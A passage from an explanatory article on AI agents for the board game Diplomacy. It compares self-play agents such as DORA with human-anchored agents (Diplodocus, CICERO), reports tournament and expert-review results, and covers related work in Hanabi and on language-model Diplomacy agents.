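| 50,000 | 36.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
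| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

These agents' scores fell as training continued, which suggests that lack of practice was not their only problem. The agent whose proposals stayed human did better throughout. This fits the idea that self-play gradually replaces human conventions with new ones. In the Diplodocus paper's experiments, DORA and a HumanDNVI-type agent also moved further from human play as they trained.

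SearchBot's score of 1.1% against six DORAs is also evidence that DORA was not merely weak, since SearchBot should have beaten six weak players easily. But the result shows only that DORAs play well together. Anthony and colleagues point out that even poor players can be hard to exploit if they all follow prearranged moves and unite against anyone who departs from them. This may be part of why a lone SearchBot scored so low.

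Both explanations probably contributed to DORA's 11.0% against six SearchBots. The experiments don't show how much each mattered, or how high the score would have risen with far more training from scratch. Two runs are too few to show how often separate runs end up with incompatible conventions. To find out, researchers would need to train many agents of increasing strength and test each against human-like players and against agents from other runs.

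### Why six-player poker was different

Self-play can succeed with more than two players, as it did in 2019 when a program beat human experts at six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues contrast DORA's results with that success. Anthony and colleagues explain that poker players often fold early, until only two remain, and that the rules forbid collusion, so the later stages of a hand are often close to a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play works well. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and players depend on alliances, so an agent needs to know how the others expect to cooperate.

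## Self-play held close to human play: Diplodocus and the step to CICERO

DORA's training loop made agents stronger but moved their play away from the conventions human players share. piKL kept search close to human play, but Jacob and colleagues used it only during games, with networks that had not learned from self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, by using a new version of piKL in DORA's training loop. In a tournament with 62 people, both had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games.

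### Imitating people, beating an imitation and playing with people

An agent can use human games to imitate people, to beat an imitation of people, or to play well with real people. Success at one doesn't ensure success at the others. An imitation policy makes blunders that people would usually avoid. A best response to that policy learns to exploit those blunders, so it may do badly when real opponents don't make them.

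Bakhtin and colleagues trained a best response of this kind, called BRBot. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error over many games), unlike Gray and colleagues' 2020 program of the same name. In each training game, BRBot maximised its score with no penalty while the other six players followed the imitation policy.

Diplodocus is meant to play well with people. Its search therefore has to predict opponents who have human habits but also notice good moves, and find a strong reply to them. A single λ, as in piKL, can't do both well.

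### A distribution over λ

The new search, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), draws a λ for every player from a fixed distribution on each iteration. It then calculates each player's policy with piKL's formula and draws an action from it. Each value of λ represents a type of player. High-λ types play much as humans do, while low-λ types mostly maximise their score. No player in the search knows the others' types, so each one prepares for a mixture of types.

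The earlier piKL example shows the effect. Humans usually choose action A, sometimes choose the better B, and almost never choose C, which has the highest expected score. If the expected scores stay fixed and all types are equally likely, the mixtures that Diplodocus uses would predict:

| Types in the mixture | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 and 0.1 (training of Diplodocus-High) | 37% | 63% | 0.01% |
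| λ = 0.0001 and 0.1 (training of Diplodocus-Low) | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| λ = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 (both agents during play) | 18% | 44% | 38% |

With a single λ of 0.001, the search would almost rule out A, the most common human action, and with 0.01 it would almost rule out C. The four-type mixture gives all three actions a substantial probability, so the agent prepares for each.

After the opening turn, Diplodocus chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001 instead of playing the mixture, so in the example it always plays C. The other players in the search still respond to it as if it could be any type, just as people at the board can't know its type. On the opening turn, the four types have λ values from 0.01 to about 0.3, and the agent uses 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

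Bakhtin and colleagues proved that if the penalty counts as part of each player's payoff, DiL-piKL's average regret per iteration shrinks towards zero for every type. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies also converge to the single equilibrium of the game with penalties, but this convergence proof doesn't cover seven-player games such as Diplomacy.

### Putting the search inside self-play

RL-DiL-piKL is DORA's training loop with DiL-piKL in place of regret matching. The proposal and value networks start as copies of networks trained on human games, then learn from self-play. Throughout training, every search penalises departures from a fixed anchor policy, which was learned from about 46,000 human games on webDiplomacy. HumanDNVI also started from networks trained on human games, but it had no such penalty.

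For each training position, the program picks one of the types at random and trains the proposal network to predict that type's policy. It also uses a randomly chosen type to continue the game. The proposal network therefore learns to suggest both human-like and score-maximising actions, and the value network is trained on the positions that both kinds of play lead to. This gave enough variety that Bakhtin and colleagues could drop double oracle, DORA's method of looking for missing actions.

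Self-play of this kind also improves the value network's estimates for positions that require accurate play. In a stalemate line, for example, the defenders can hold off any attack as long as they give the right orders each turn. If imitation policies played out the game, one of the defenders would probably blunder, so a value network trained on those games would underestimate the defenders' position. Stronger but still human-like policies hold the line more reliably, so training on their games makes the estimate more accurate.

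The two versions of Diplodocus differ only in their training types. In Diplodocus-High, the less human-like type has λ = 0.01, so both types stay fairly close to human play. In Diplodocus-Low, the less human-like type has λ = 0.0001, so it can depart from human play for very small gains.

### Results against other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games, drawing all seven players at random from a pool of that agent and eight others. Most of the eight others searched with networks trained on human games. The table gives each agent's average score, with a standard error of about one point. The seven agents in the table all used the same network design.

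| Agent | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from human networks, with human proposals | 20% |
| BRBot | Games against the imitation policy | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from human networks | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Human games only, with search during play | 14% |
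| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |

DNVI and DNVI-NPU are retrained versions of HumanDNVI and HumanDNVI-NPU. DNVI is the most informative comparison because, like Diplodocus, it starts from human networks and trains by self-play, but it has no anchor. It scored about half as much as Diplodocus. The original SearchBot, which used older networks, averaged 7%.

A further experiment indicates that the gain came from using the new search in both training and play. When Bakhtin and colleagues added DiL-piKL only during play, to networks trained on human games, it did little or no better than ordinary hedge. It raised scores considerably when the networks had also trained with it.

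At intervals during training, Bakhtin and colleagues also measured each agent's score against six HedgeBots and how often its proposal network's most probable choice matched the human player's in about 630 games held out of the training data. Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially while its accuracy stayed high. DNVI and DORA, which drifted away from human play as they trained, did far worse on both measures. The anchor therefore prevented much of the drift that self-play had caused in earlier agents, at least at Diplodocus-High's settings.

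The pool favours agents that fit in with human-derived play, since most of its members play that way. Five of the eight also used DiL-piKL, which may have suited Diplodocus in particular. Games with people were a more independent test.

### The tournament with people

The tournament had 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each. The 62 human participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy and ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. Bakhtin and colleagues paid them by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

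Players had five minutes per turn. Games could end at random, which kept them to a few hours. From 1909 on the game's calendar, each new year brought a 20% chance that the game would stop, rising to 40% in 1913. The agents had trained with this rule, and the human players knew the probabilities.

Bakhtin and colleagues ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games, including the four agents, by Elo rating. The ratings adjust for opponents' strength and the power each player was assigned, because some powers have better prospects than others. The table shows the top six and DORA, with standard errors for the average scores.

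| Participant | Elo rank | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Human | 4 | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| Human | 5 | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one played two games and the other only one.

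Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above the 14.3% baseline, so they were clearly better than the average player in these games. Their lead over DORA is also unlikely to be due to chance. Diplodocus-High's leads over the best-rated human and BRBot are much less certain. It scored two points more than the human, who played only 13 games, and four points more than BRBot, a difference with a standard error of nearly six points.

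Bakhtin and colleagues therefore conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts in this group. They don't claim to have shown that it is better than the best humans, or that the tournament alone clearly separates it from BRBot. The pool is stronger evidence for its lead over BRBot, because Diplodocus scored at least ten points more there, with small standard errors.

A mistake in running the games adds some uncertainty to the results. The contractor ended roughly the first 80 games, about 40% of the tournament, too early, so too many finished between 1909 and 1911. Under the correct rule, about half of the games that reached 1909 would have been stopped by the start of 1911. Both the human players and the agents had planned for later endings.

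### What expert reviewers thought of the agents

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent had played in each. Every expert received seven games per agent, one for each power, and no two experts saw the same games. These were their judgements of each agent's strength:

| Agent | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Exceptional | Very weak | Very strong |
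| Diplodocus-High | Practical but boring | Strong | Generally strong |
| BRBot | Better than the average human | Fairly weak | Middling |
| DORA | Not great | Very weak | Poor |

All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Experts 1 and 3 thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest, while Expert 2 chose Diplodocus-High. Expert 1 placed BRBot slightly ahead of Diplodocus-High.

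The experts disagreed most about Diplodocus-Low's habit of leaving its own territory undefended to attack elsewhere. Expert 2 thought these "questionable adventures" generally failed. Expert 1 admired how the agent recovered from positions that seemed lost, but found it too aggressive for tournament play. Expert 3 thought some of its unusual moves were stronger than what a human would have played. The experts may simply have seen different outcomes, since a risky plan can succeed in one set of seven games and fail in the next.

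Their comments on the weaker agents fit the explanations for why those agents struggled with people. According to Expert 1, DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what humans were likely to do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. BRBot sent friendly signals to almost everyone, including support orders that made no sense. Expert 1 noted that offering an alliance to every player amounts to offering none, though such signals may have worked on the imitation policy.

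Diplodocus had its own problems with cooperation. Expert 3 observed that when Diplodocus-High's preferred ally turned it down, it often kept proposing the same alliance instead of looking for another. Expert 1 found that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and sometimes dropped one before benefiting from it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of Diplodocus by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO. As Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built mostly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players didn't attack, because a German navy seemed no threat to them. In one game as England, Diplodocus gave up its entire homeland, so it could not build new units, but it later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position. In another game, as Italy, it won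 Zijlstra's trust with friendly support orders, then attacked once he had left himself exposed.

Zijlstra now fights harder for easily defended regions such as Scandinavia and Iberia, even if it means losing home centres. He still avoids Diplodocus's full German opening. He suspects it would raise his average, but he dislikes the risk of ruining a game he could otherwise have played well. His account is one player's recollection, but it shows that an agent can stay close enough to human play to find allies and still use strategies that experienced humans avoid.

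### What CICERO took from piKL

CICERO's planner used DiL-piKL to predict what the other players would do, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Like Diplodocus, it used a smaller λ for its own action than for its model of the others, and it took its value network from self-play with a fixed human anchor. The main change was that the anchor policy used during games also depended on the players' messages. If England promised to leave the English Channel, the anchor gave that withdrawal a higher probability, while the search also accounted for whether England would gain by breaking its promise. Self-play did not simulate conversations, which would have required too much computation. Its anchor instead modeled all seven players' actions jointly, which captured some of the coordination that messages produce in human games.

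CICERO also needed components for dialogue that no-press agents lack. The planner chose an action for CICERO and one for the recipient, a language model wrote a message to match, and filters rejected messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically harmful. In 40 anonymous online games, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Much of this success may have come from the planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis in which Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute CICERO's results mainly to strategy, not communication.

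### The same idea in Hanabi

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. The team can score up to 25 points but gets nothing if it makes three wrong plays. Good play depends heavily on conventions about what a hint means.

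Their agent, piKL3, uses piKL with a range of λ values to model humans of different skill levels, trains a best response to that model with a penalty for departing from human play, and searches again during games to avoid serious mistakes. The baseline was an ordinary best response to an imitation policy, much like BRBot in Diplomacy. The human data came from about 240,000 two-player games.

In the first experiment, 56 people of varied ability each played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. Teams with piKL3 averaged 17.18 points, teams with the baseline 16.73 and teams with a human expert 14.54. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. Among the 14 testers who were experts, human partners did best, averaging 23.14 points against 19.29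 for piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, which help them understand one another's play.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the baseline (p = 0.097), and reached the full 25 points in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the baseline (p = 0.058). Both differences favor piKL3, as in the Diplomacy tournament, but neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The baseline had averaged 23.19 with the imitation policy it trained against, about two points more than with human experts. This fits the concern that such an agent adapts too closely to its model of humans.

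### Later no-press agents built on language models

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, to play no-press Diplomacy. DipNet played games to generate training positions, and piKL, anchored to DipNet, evaluated the actions. The language model then learned to reproduce the search's choices, writing the order for one unit at a time. Xu and colleagues estimate that this took 1.5% of the training data CICERO needed.

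Each game put one copy of an agent against six copies of another, and no agent searched during play. DipLLM averaged 23.0%, CICERO 20.8%, DNVI 6.6% and DORA 5.7%. The older agents get much of their strength from search, so this setting put them at a disadvantage, and CICERO also played without the messages it was designed for. In a separate test, DipLLM still won more than one game in seven against six copies of CICERO that did search.

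Training on Diplomacy raised the language model's score against six DipNets from 9.9% to 29.4%. In a pool with general-purpose language models, DipLLM averaged 60.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini 16.3% and DeepSeek-R1 14.6%.

*Richelieu* (2024) describes a language-model agent that uses no database of human games. The agent plays against itself, stores what happened in memory and consults similar situations later. In no-press games it outscored SearchBot, DORA and CICERO. Its language model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas DORA began without human knowledge, so Richelieu's success is not a clear counterexample to DORA's failure. When Xu and colleagues built an agent with similar prompting methods, it performed so poorly that they left it out of their main comparison.

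Other language-model research uses the game with messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software for testing any language model on it, and *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models on it by reinforcement learning. The no-press results for DipLLM and Richelieu come from games against other programs, not including Diplodocus, so they don't show whether a language-model agent would do better than Diplodocus in games with people.
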